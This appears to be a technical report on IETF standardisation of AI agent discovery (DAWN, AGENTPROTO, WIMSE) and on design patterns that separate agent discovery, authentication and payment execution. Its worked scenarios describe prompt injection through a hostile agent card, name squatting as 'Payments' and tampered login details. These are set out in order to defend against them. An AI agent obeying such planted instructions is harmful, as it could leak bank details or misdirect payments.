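On 21 July 2026, the IETF held a two-hour meeting in Vienna on whether to form the group. According to the minutes (IETF, 2026), Rachid Bouziane argued that the group needed to define trust before it defined discovery. Usama Sardar wanted trust in scope because some agents that a client discovers at Internet scale might be malicious. Peter Liu asked whether the scope should include trust anchors, the keys or authorities that a client trusts from the start.

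Éric Vyncke, the IETF area director responsible for the proposal, insisted that the group needed a narrow scope to succeed. Jonathan Rosenberg called Internet-wide discovery unsolvable and wanted to cover only discovery within a single domain or organization, where a trust boundary already exists. Jari Arkko preferred to cover only discovery from a known, trusted party.

Sardar and Rosenberg disagreed less than it may seem, because Sardar was worried about finding unknown parties and Rosenberg proposed not looking for them. Developers could still use a protocol designed for known parties to find unknown ones, and a lookup format can't prevent that.

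Eric Rescorla raised a different objection, warning that the group would solve an easy problem that fits DNS and had no plan for anything difficult. He also considered discovery at Internet scale implausible and asked whether the IETF should do any of this work.

To close the responsibility gap, Naveed Ihsanullah made the more useful suggestion that, before starting protocol work, the group list the identity and accountability properties DAWN depends on and state whether DAWN or another group is responsible for each. This would not require a wider scope. Ihsanullah does have a stake in the answer. Domain Brief's *Ein halbes Dutzend Vorschläge will KI-Agenten ins Adressbuch des Internets schreiben*, a German newsletter article, identifies Ihsanullah as the technical head of a lab at the domain company Identity Digital and the author of DNSid, a proposal for giving agents a lasting identity.

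At the end, Vyncke was still unsure whether the IETF would charter the group but felt much more positive about it than before.

### What changed between August and October

Formal drafting began in late August under a new name, *Discovery of Agents With Names*. The table compares the IETF's version of 25 August (IETF, 2026) with its revision of 28 August and the charter it approved on 22 October.

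| Subject | 25 August | 28 August | 22 October, approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity of discovery data | No mention | The group "will consider" integrity and confidentiality | The group "will provide" integrity; no mention of confidentiality |
| Identity | Excludes stable identifiers | Excludes stable identifiers | Excludes identity management |
| Trust | Excludes managing and evaluating trust, but not protocols for exchanging trust information | Excludes everything beyond secure exchange of content | Excludes everything beyond secure exchange of content |
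| Search and choice | Excludes indexing across the Internet | Excludes indexing across the Internet | Also excludes open-ended search, ranking and selection |
| Setting | Local networks, within organizations and between them | Same | Local networks, within organizations, and between parties with a trust relationship |

All three versions exclude communication after the initial discovery.

Much of the October wording addresses objections that members of the IETF's steering group raised in August, when they voted on whether the charter was ready for outside review. In the IETF's ballot record, Roman Danyliw blocked the charter and asked whether a group that only had to "consider" security properties could ignore them. He also asked how "between organizations" differed from the whole Internet, and what the minimum discovery information was. The approved charter makes integrity a requirement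 and limits discovery between organizations to cooperating parties. It leaves the group to define the minimum information but gives type, address, protocol and services as examples.

Mohamed Boucadair had withdrawn an earlier block but still asked whether a client always starts from a name it already knows. The approved charter contains no direct answer, but one of its examples is finding all the agents in a shop, which a client could do without knowing any agent's name.

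The integrity requirement should let a host agent detect whether somebody altered agent B's record in transit, but like a signature, it can't prove that the record is true. Dropping confidentiality matters less for the records, since the charter covers only public information, but a query could still reveal that a company is about to pay an invoice. The charter allows the group to use existing protocols for "any needed" privacy, though.

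The change to the trust exclusion between 25 and 28 August received less attention but may matter more. Under the earlier wording, the group could have defined a way to send an auditor's report on B along with B's address. *IETF Defers DAWN Charter Despite 12 Drafts and Broad Industry Support* (Hayes, 2026) reports that the July draft also covered attestation evidence, which typically means signed proof of what software a system runs. This news report is a weak source because it was written by AI.

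### Should discovery include trust?

Vyncke and Charles Eckel, another area director, made the practical case for a narrow discovery layer. Vyncke feared that a group with a broad task would never finish. Eckel, who oversees the related AGENTPROTO proposal, voted for DAWN's charter and welcomed its exclusions because they leave identity and authorization to other efforts. Even with a narrow scope, the 25 August draft set a December 2027 target for submitting the protocol.

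A narrow discovery layer can also be safer. If the same service finds and rates agents, the party that recommends an agent also vouches for it. Separating the two jobs lets the company choose its own evaluator and demand stronger evidence for a payments agent than for a weather agent.

Bouziane's argument for defining trust first is strongest regarding the data that discovery should deliver. If a needed fact is missing, developers may use whatever else they have. A2A's agent card has no stable identifier, for example, so developers used display names instead. DAWN's August drafts risked the same mistake by excluding stable identifiers. The October wording seems to allow an identifier in the minimum information, as long as the group doesn't manage who gets which one.

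Several industry projects aim to build a wider discovery layer. *Google, Microsoft Back Draft AI Agent Discovery Spec* (Southern, 2026) reports that a coalition including Google, Microsoft and GitHub published the Agentic Resource Discovery specification (ARD) as a way for agents to find and verify tools. The project's introduction, *Agentic Resource Discovery Specification*, notes that a person now usually has to find a resource, judge whether it is trustworthy and connect it, and argues that this stops working when every vendor publishes its own resources.

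A person who finds a resource by hand also judges it. If software finds the resource instead, somebody still has to judge it. The *ARD Specification* partly addresses this in its sections on publisher authority and verification. The Linux Foundation's planned Agent Name Service also combines several jobs. Computer Weekly's *Linux Foundation details intent to launch Agent Name Service* describes it as an extension of DNS for identity, verification and discovery.

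A wide layer makes it less likely that everybody forgets to verify the publisher, but it also makes it easier for a developer to mistake "verified" for "safe". DAWN's narrow scope is reasonable for parties that already trust each other. Its main weakness is that the charter doesn't require Ihsanullah's list of dependencies. The group will work on its documents in parallel and may hold back the architecture document until the protocol is stable. The protocol could therefore be nearly finished before anyone writes down which checks it relies on others to make.

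### What the other groups have taken on

The IETF began sorting out the overlap before DAWN existed. The Internet Society's guide to the March 2026 meeting lists a session to coordinate work on agent communication and identify groups already dealing with it. DAWN's charter now requires it to coordinate with WIMSE, which works on the identity of software workloads, and OAUTH, which works on authorization. The charter also mentions AGENTPROTO, a proposal for communication between agents.

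Coordination doesn't oblige any of these groups to take on a task. In the July slides by AGENTPROTO's chairs, the IETF lists related groups with the remark "we cannot direct it". DAWN's charter likewise states only that a future charter or other groups "may" take on the tasks it excludes.

WIMSE has made the most concrete start. In August, Eckel reported that the group was partway through adopting a draft on agent identity and authorization. An adopted draft is a starting point for the group's work, so its content can still change. Eckel added that the draft refers to OAuth for the details of delegation.

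AGENTPROTO also relies on OAuth. According to the request for its first meeting, IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols*, its proposers expect the OAuth and WIMSE groups to make any changes it needs to their protocols. The draft minutes of that meeting on 23 July, IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), record Suresh Krishnan saying that OAuth was the expected place to settle what an agent is authorized to do and how to communicate that policy. But Kathleen Moriarty noted that people had found OAuth a poor fit, and Stephen Farrell worried that the authorization information was very complicated and that nobody had shown how to pass it around safely.

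Participants voted 154 to 51 to form a group with the proposed charter, but also voted 124 to 38 that its initial scope was not correct. The IETF's July status page, *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)*, lists no approved charter. DAWN's October charter includes AGENTPROTO among the working groups, which suggests that it has formed or soon will, but does not specify what work it has taken on.

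The IETF's announcements from 5 to 18 November (IETF, 2026) include one relevant standard, RFC 10070, which updates how OAuth clients authenticate. It concerns the client's identity, so a host agent can't use it to judge whether B is fit to pay invoices. The announcements include nothing from DAWN or AGENTPROTO, but this is weak evidence that they are inactive, because the list mainly carries formal decisions and finished documents, and early drafts appear elsewhere.

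One handover between groups does seem to work. According to Flanagan's *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (2026), the AIPREF group, which lets publishers state how AI systems may use their content, leaves crawler authentication to others. The Web Bot Auth group has taken it on. Flanagan finds less duplication among standards groups than one might expect, which saves effort but can also mean that no second group catches a check the first one omits.

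Web Bot Auth doesn't fully cover the checks that DAWN excludes, because its charter, IETF's *Web Bot Auth*, excludes agent-to-agent interfaces, end-user authentication and reputation. MCP's developers haven't settled these matters either. According to Model Context Protocol's *Agents Charter*, systems built on agents currently leave capability discovery and delegation to "ad hoc conventions".

### Checks without an owner

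None of these groups has clearly taken on checking whether an agent's description is true. DAWN excludes trust evaluation, Web Bot Auth excludes reputation, and AGENTPROTO's proposed charter excluded the security of agents' behavior. Altanai Bisht objected to the last exclusion in July, arguing that the protocol should at least provide audit signals to help applications detect misuse. Outside the IETF, a small project described in Agent Community's *Trust* (2026) set out in June to define what makes an agent trustworthy and how to assess it, but the project is still forming.

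A standard could at least define how an auditor reports an agent's test results and how a host agent verifies who wrote the report. The 25 August draft allowed DAWN to do some of this.

A second open question is who is responsible for an agent after it has acted. At the AGENTPROTO meeting, Ihsanullah pointed out that an audit is useful only if it identifies who was responsible. WIMSE and OAuth deal with credentials for running software, but these credentials expire and don't identify a lasting owner. Ihsanullah asked whether the group would treat durable ownership as a missing building block, and the minutes record no answer. If B kept the €4,800 and shut down, the company might learn from its logs which key B had used but still not know whom to sue.

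DNSid is meant to fill this gap. According to Domain Brief, it would keep the accountable party traceable even after an agent's key or domain changed hands. The same article describes a rival proposal from Groundmark, a project by Elliot Noss. Under that proposal, an identity service would confirm details about the agent's operator and would have to disclose how it checked them. Both proposals come from interested parties, and the IETF has not made either a standard.

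It is also unclear who should withdraw permission across organizations. Pamela Dingle warned at the same meeting that starting a session is easy but revoking it is hard, especially if the agent is no longer available. The company can stop its own host agent from calling A, but it may have no way to reach a subcontractor that A has already given part of the job.

No standards group could decide for the company whether to call an agent. The survey by Jimenez and colleagues has no component for that decision, and Zheng and Zhang found gaps in the consent rules of all four protocols they compared. A standard could still make it harder to overlook that nobody has made this decision. For example, a registry could state in each result that it has verified B's publisher but not tested B's claims, which would give the host agent's developer less reason to treat the listing as approval.

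## Design patterns that keep discovery, authentication and execution apart

Standards groups haven't yet decided who should make which check, so the accounts department has to put its own checks between the registry's answer and the €4,800 transfer. Seven design patterns help with this, and a company usually needs several because each deals with a different failure.

### Discovery that can only read

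The easiest pattern to implement is to limit the discovery component to sending searches and passing on the results. It holds no credentials that an attacker could steal, and it can't start programs or call the agents it finds. Its queries describe the job in general terms and leave out the supplier and the amount, because the registry's operator can read them.

An attacker who takes over the discovery component can change the search results but can't pay anyone. The changed results still go to the next step, so the pattern limits the damage but doesn't ensure that the results are accurate. It requires little more than a separate process with its own network rules.

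Three projects apply this pattern together. The AI Catalog is a file format that companies use to list their agents, tools and skills on their own domains. Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD) defines how to search many such catalogs. AGNTCY's Agent Directory Service (ADS) stores signed records and answers ARD queries. AGNTCY states that "ADS doesn't invoke anything", and Google's *Announcing the Agentic Resource Discovery specification* describes ARD as having no role after discovery.

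Parts of the stack are already in use. InfoQ's *Google and Industry Partners Announce Agentic Resource Discovery Specification for AI Agents* (2026) lists GitHub's Agent Finder and Hugging Face's Discover Tool as early implementations. ADS can list its entries through ARD, but AGNTCY has not yet added ARD's main search request. Neither AGNTCY nor Google reports a security test of the separation.

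AGNTCY's stack leaves the client to decide whether to call an agent, and its sample application calls the first result that passes a signature check. Jennifer Marsman of Microsoft, quoted by InfoQ, warns that ARD "doesn't replace authentication, authorization, governance, or organizational trust decisions".

One ARD search service can also pass on results from other search services. Agent Community's *ARD finds AID proves* points out that the client then relies on each registry's copy of somebody else's catalog, so the weakest registry determines how far the client can trust the results. ARD's *How to build a client* therefore tells developers to let the operator choose which search services a client may query.

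### A reader model without tools

The host agent's model is a poor choice for reading B's card because it can also order payments. A separate model with no tools, memory or company data can read it instead. This model fills in only fixed fields, such as whether B pays invoices, in which of four currencies and by which of three methods, and ordinary code discards any other output.

With those fields, the reader has 2 × 4 × 3 = 24 possible answers. An attacker who completely controls the reader can choose any of these answers but can't pass a sentence to the host agent. A free-text "summary" field would remove this protection, since the reader might copy B's instructions into it. Simon Willison described the general idea in 2023: one model reads untrusted text, and another uses the tools and never sees that text.

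The reader can still be wrong about B, since even the best judge in the card-validator study missed some hostile cards. The pattern also requires one model call per card and loses some detail, because a fixed field can't record an unusual condition in B's terms.

ARD limits which descriptions enter the model's context, mainly to save space, but this also provides a weaker form of protection. Its client guide recommends loading only the chosen resource's description, while its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* describes adding the two or three most relevant ones. Cutting ten publishers to three would reduce the attack paths counted earlier from 40 to 3 × 4 = 12. But publishers write the text that determines relevance, so hostile cards may be especially common among those three.

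### An admission record

Admission turns a search result into the company's own record of an agent, and every later step uses that record. An administrator approves the agent, or a fixed rule does so for harmless jobs. The software then saves the agent's identifier, address, key and other facts that must stay together, along with the jobs the agent may do. Admission doesn't show that an agent is honest, and every new agent has to wait for a review.

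ADS does part of this automatically because, as AGNTCY explains, it identifies each record by a hash of its content. Each hash identifies only one version, so the company still needs its own identifier for the agent across versions. ADS also supports readable names, such as example.org/my-agent, that map to a record. A host agent that saved only the name could get a different record later.

OpenAgenet builds a whole network around admission. Xu (2026), in *OpenAgenet / OAN White Paper*, describes these steps:

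1. A provider creates a signed identity and description for its agent.
2. A registrar checks them and submits them to a central service called Root.
3. Root checks them again and publishes the accepted version as a signed package.
4. Discovery nodes copy the package, and each node shows only agents in the subject areas it has permission to cover.

Whoever controls the current version must authorize a new one, so a stranger can't take over a listing with a new key. Root also doesn't handle the traffic between agents.

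In Xu's tests, accepted records reached every discovery node in all 80 runs. On one machine, about 5,000 records took 21 to 24 seconds. Across three machines, 30 records took about 18 seconds and 2,000 took about eight minutes. The prototype rejected the invalid and unauthorized inputs in its tests. For three example applications, however, Xu reports only 21 offline checks and no live runs.

The project's public pilot listed 22,088 resources. Its main registrar had registered 86% of them and had permission for every subject area, so the pilot hardly tests the limits between areas. A later monograph, *OpenAgenet* (Xu, 2026), adds that a discovery node may temporarily show an older copy. A suspended agent could therefore still appear in the results, so the caller has to check its status.

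### Proof from the endpoint before any credential

Before sending anything secret, the host agent should verify the server's identity. It opens an encrypted connection to the saved address and has the server prove that it holds the saved key, as in AID's optional check. It then sends the credential over the same connection, because looking up the address again could lead to a different machine.

This stops B from answering in A's place. It doesn't help if A is dishonest or an attacker has stolen A's private key. It adds one exchange to each new connection, and A has to support it. After an ordinary key change, the host agent will refuse to call A until somebody updates the record.

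ARD's client guide describes a similar check without a saved key. The client takes the publisher's domain from the entry's identifier, confirms that the publisher's identity belongs to that domain, and verifies the signature. specification.website's *Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD)* warns that this check is circular if someone who can alter the catalog can also alter the stored key. An attacker who took over A's web server might replace both, and comparing the new key with one saved at admission would reveal the change. Agent Community notes that ARD makes signatures optional, so a client that requires them will reject some entries that follow the specification.

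Trusted Shops' *ADR-009* proposes a compromise for key changes. Each entry on its approved list contains a domain and the address of that domain's keys. If a response uses an unknown key, the agent downloads the keys again and rejects the response if the key is still missing. This saves the administrator work, but whoever controls the key address can add a key.

### Tokens for one recipient

A short-lived token names one recipient and one job and expires within minutes. B can't use a token issued for B to order payments from A. If someone steals a token issued for A, they can use it at A until it expires, unless A also requires proof that the caller has the host agent's private key.

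The request needs similar protection. In the *OpenAgenet / OAN Yellow Paper* (2026), the caller sends the target's identifier, a hash of the request's content, the time, a single-use random number and a signature. Someone who intercepts the request can't redirect it, change the account number or send it again. These measures don't catch a wrong account number that the host agent entered.

Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InterSAGE*, combine short-lived tokens with checks at discovery. Their design has four layers: identity, discovery, trust negotiation and accountability. The identity layer gives each agent a signed credential that sets its maximum powers, S_max. During discovery, the caller makes four checks on each skill or tool that an agent claims:

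- A valid issuer signed the claim.
- The claim belongs to this agent.
- The powers it requires are within the agent's S_max.
- It hasn't expired, and nobody has revoked it.

The two agents then authenticate each other and receive session tokens with these powers:

S_session = S_policy ∩ S_max(caller) ∩ S_max(agent called)

The symbol ∩ means what the sets have in common, and S_policy is what the called agent allows this caller to do. A mistake in that policy can't give either agent more power than both credentials allow. The accountability layer keeps signed logs of what each agent did.

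The formula doesn't suit every kind of delegation. If the host agent calls A because only A may transfer money, that permission isn't in both credentials, so the company would have to give it to the host agent too. The discovery checks also don't fully support Zou and colleagues' claim that agents can't advertise capabilities they lack. A signature shows that an issuer made the claim about a capability, but B's owner might run the payment service that issued it.

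InterSAGE is only a proposal so far. Zou and colleagues leave performance tests, formal proofs and attack tests to later work, and they acknowledge that a compromise of the central registry would be catastrophic. The session's shared secret is a hash of values that the two agents send each other, so anyone who could read those messages could compute it. The exchange therefore needs to run over an encrypted channel.

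### A gate before each action

Even when the endpoint is genuine and the token is narrow, the system still has to decide whether a specific action, such as a payment, should go ahead. A gate makes that decision by applying rules just before the action. AWS's *Secure multi-agent orchestration* recommends enforcing these rules where agents use tools, and *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a gate in detail.

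Faramesh converts a proposed action into a standard form, so that the order of its fields makes no difference, and computes its hash. It then checks the action against the company's policy and the current state of the system, and permits it, denies it or defers it to a human. Each permit is signed, expires, and is valid only for that hash. The component that carries out actions rejects any action without a matching permit.

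Fatmi tested a prototype on one computer with generated requests:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Time per decision | Median 2.24 ms, 95% within 9.61 ms |
| Calls that went around the gate | 0 of 10,000 succeeded |
| Old permits reused for a new action | 0 of 10,000 succeeded |
| Permits from an outdated policy | 0 of 50,000 succeeded |
| One action requested a million times | No double execution |
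| Timeout or emergency stop | Denied or deferred in all 200 cases |

These results show that the permit check works when the software carrying out the action enforces it. The test couldn't show whether a real host agent would have another way to act, such as a bank password in its settings. Fatmi defines "coverage" as one minus the share of attempts that ran without a valid permit, and reports 0.9993 in normal operation. By that definition, about seven in 10,000 attempts ran without one, which is hard to reconcile with the table. Fatmi attributes the gap to deliberate faults and malformed requests in the test.

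Faramesh doesn't check intent, so if B's text leads the host agent to propose a payment that the policy allows, the gate will permit it. The tests of *PACE* are better evidence about hostile text because they used real models with a check at each call.

If the action includes the agent's identifier, retrying a payment with a backup agent produces a new hash, so a duplicate check based on the hash will miss it. The policy should therefore check separately whether the company has already tried to pay that invoice number.

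### Refusal instead of a lower score

Some systems make trust one factor in a ranking, so a good match can make up for poor trust. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) found this weakness in an agent's memory, where a weighted sum of relevance, trust and other factors determined which stored items the agent used. In the released version, the weight on trust was too small to have any effect.

The same could happen with agents. Suppose a registry calculates 0.6 × relevance + 0.1 × trust:

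- Agent A: 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.535
- Agent B: 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.540

B comes first with no trust at all. A yes-or-no check before the ranking would remove B however relevant its card was.

OpenAgenet has a rule against this mistake. In the monograph, Xu writes that callers must not treat search results as permission to call, and that no search score can replace the evidence about identity and publication. ARD and Agent Finder's *How agents search* similarly forbid clients from treating the relevance score as a safety rating. A careless client can still ignore the rule, because the score arrives as an ordinary number from 0 to 100.

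The host agent should stop when a check fails, can't finish or gives two answers. This prevents it from silently choosing between agents with the same name, but it also means that every outage delays payments. It can also let an attacker block work. If the company's software looks agents up by display name and refuses duplicates, B can stop all payments by calling itself "Payments". Looking agents up by the company's own identifiers avoids this.

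Delays create pressure to turn checks off. Trusted Shops allows an override of its approved list for testing but prohibits it in live systems.

### When one gateway searches and calls

Some products put search and control in one service. Google's Agent Registry lets users search for agents and tools, and also enforces rules on outgoing calls and pins tool versions. Zou and colleagues describe IBM's ContextForge as a gateway that forwards MCP, A2A and ordinary web requests.

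Such a gateway is defensible when the company controls it and it searches only admitted agents. ARD's documentation distinguishes searching among known tools from deciding which tools should be known. A gateway that only searches known agents can't introduce B. It can also keep credentials away from the host agent and apply the same policy to every call, which may be safer than relying on each developer to write the checks.

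The search component must not be able to add agents to the approved list, and each call should name its target so the gateway can check it. The company also has to accept that one flaw in the gateway could expose every credential it holds.

If an outside registry runs the gateway, the company could reasonably use it for public weather data, as long as the query includes no credentials or private information. For payments, the company would need its own gate in front of the gateway and a token that the gateway can't use for anything else.

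### The invoice in a separated pipeline

The pseudocode below combines all seven patterns. FIND looks for new agents, ADMIT records the ones an administrator approves, and PAY handles an invoice.

```
FIND(job)
  for each result in search(job):         # no credentials or invoice data
    card  = fetch(result.card_address)    # proxy blocks internal addresses
    facts = reader_model(card.text)       # no tools, fixed fields only
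    add card and facts to review queue

ADMIT(card, facts)                        # an administrator decides
  save id, card_address, address, key,
       login_server, hash(card), jobs

PAY(invoice)
  agent = approved record for "pay invoice"
  if there is not exactly one:               REFUSE
  if hash(fetch(agent.card_address))
       differs from the saved hash:          REFUSE

  connection = open(agent.address)        # no redirects
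  if server cannot prove agent.key:          REFUSE

  action = invoice number, agent.id, amount,
           payee account from supplier file
  if gate(action) is not PERMIT:             REFUSE

  token = login(agent.login_server,
                only for this action, expires in 2 minutes)
  reply = send(connection, action, token)
  if there is no reply:                      HOLD for an employee
  mark as paid when the bank statement shows the transfer
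```

The host agent's model is allowed to request PAY with an invoice number, and ordinary code supplies everything else. For the €4,800 invoice, the code finds A's record, checks that A's card is unchanged, and confirms that A's server has the right key. The gate compares the amount with the purchase order and checks that nobody has tried to pay this invoice before. Above some limit, it also requires approval from an employee, who sees the payee's account from the supplier file.

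Text from search results never gets past the review queue. If no approved agent can do the job, PAY stops and an administrator has to admit one. A company with a backup agent would need a fixed order of preference, because this version does not proceed when it finds two records.

The token is the part most likely to be weaker in practice. Many login servers can limit a token to one recipient and a general permission such as "make payments", but not to one invoice. A would then have to check the amount and account in the request, and the company couldn't be sure that A does.

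### Four failures replayed

| Failure | Check that stops it | Harm that could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| B's card contains an instruction to send out the file of bank details | The reader has no tools and no free-text output | The reader describes B favorably, an administrator approves B, and B keeps a payment |
| An attacker changes A's login details to point to a fake login page | PAY requests tokens only from the saved login server | An employee reaches the fake page through another program and enters a password |
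| B, approved only for exchange rates, renames itself "Payments" | PAY looks up the company's record, and B's record doesn't include the job "pay invoice" | An administrator sees two agents called "Payments" and gives the job to the wrong one |
| Somebody changes the address in A's card after approval | The hash differs, so PAY refuses | A's operator changes the software and leaves the card alone |

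In three of the four rows, the remaining harm depends on a person making a mistake, so the review screen needs as much care as the code. It should show the agent's domain, key and existing permissions next to its name, and mark which facts came from the agent's own card.

The problem in the last row is harder to fix, because PAY can't detect that A has become dishonest before the money moves. The narrow token should limit the loss to €4,800 and the data in the request, and the bank statement would show that the supplier wasn't paid. But the limit holds only if the bank also enforces it. If A has standing access to the company's account, it can take more than the invoice amount, no matter which token the host agent sent.

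### What the checks cost

The automated checks add little delay to a payment. Fatmi's gate took about two milliseconds, and proving the endpoint's key takes one extra exchange. The reader model is slower, but it runs before admission. Waiting for a person takes much longer than all of these checks together.

Most false rejections probably come from legitimate changes. If A's operator edits its card once a month and each review takes one working day, the company can't pay through A for about 12 working days a year. Pinning only the address, key and login settings would avoid many of these interruptions. Strict gates can also block useful work, as they did in some of the *PACE* tests.

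More components also mean more outages. PAY needs the record store, the server with A's card, A itself, the gate and the login server. If each is available 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, all five are available at the same time about 99.5% of the time (0.999⁵). PAY then can't finish for about 44 hours a year, compared with about nine hours if it needed only one component.

Operator workload is the hardest requirement to estimate. AWS describes five levels of maturity for multi-agent systems. The third includes separate signing keys for each group of agents that crosses a trust boundary, and the fifth includes continuous configuration checks and rehearsed incident responses. AWS sells most of the products it lists for this, and a small company can start with much less. A file of approved agents and a short program that runs before the payment call would cover the most important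 decisions.

### When a fixed list is better

PAY never uses a search result directly, so the pipeline is close to a fixed list with an organized way to add entries. Search may not be worth building for the accounts department. The department needs one or two payment agents and will rarely replace them, and a bad choice could be expensive. An administrator can find a new agent by hand and enter its details.

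A fixed list removes FIND, the reader and the review queue, so outsiders can no longer put text in front of the administrator. The checks in PAY are still needed because A's domain can get a new owner and the host agent can propose the wrong payment.

Xu notes that early agent systems ran inside one application, where the trusted components were already known. Many companies are still in that position, and for them open discovery adds risk without much benefit. A fixed list of trusted agents becomes hard to maintain when a company uses hundreds of agents from many partners and the agents' addresses change often. In that case, a registry that contains only internally approved agents is easier to maintain and keeps the same restriction.

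Searching an open registry at run time makes most sense when there are many options and a mistake would do little harm. An agent that compares public weather forecasts could try a new source every day. It would need no credentials or private data, and it could catch a wrong answer by checking a second source. If the company running the agent later wanted it to buy weather insurance, the company should first put the insurers on an approved list.
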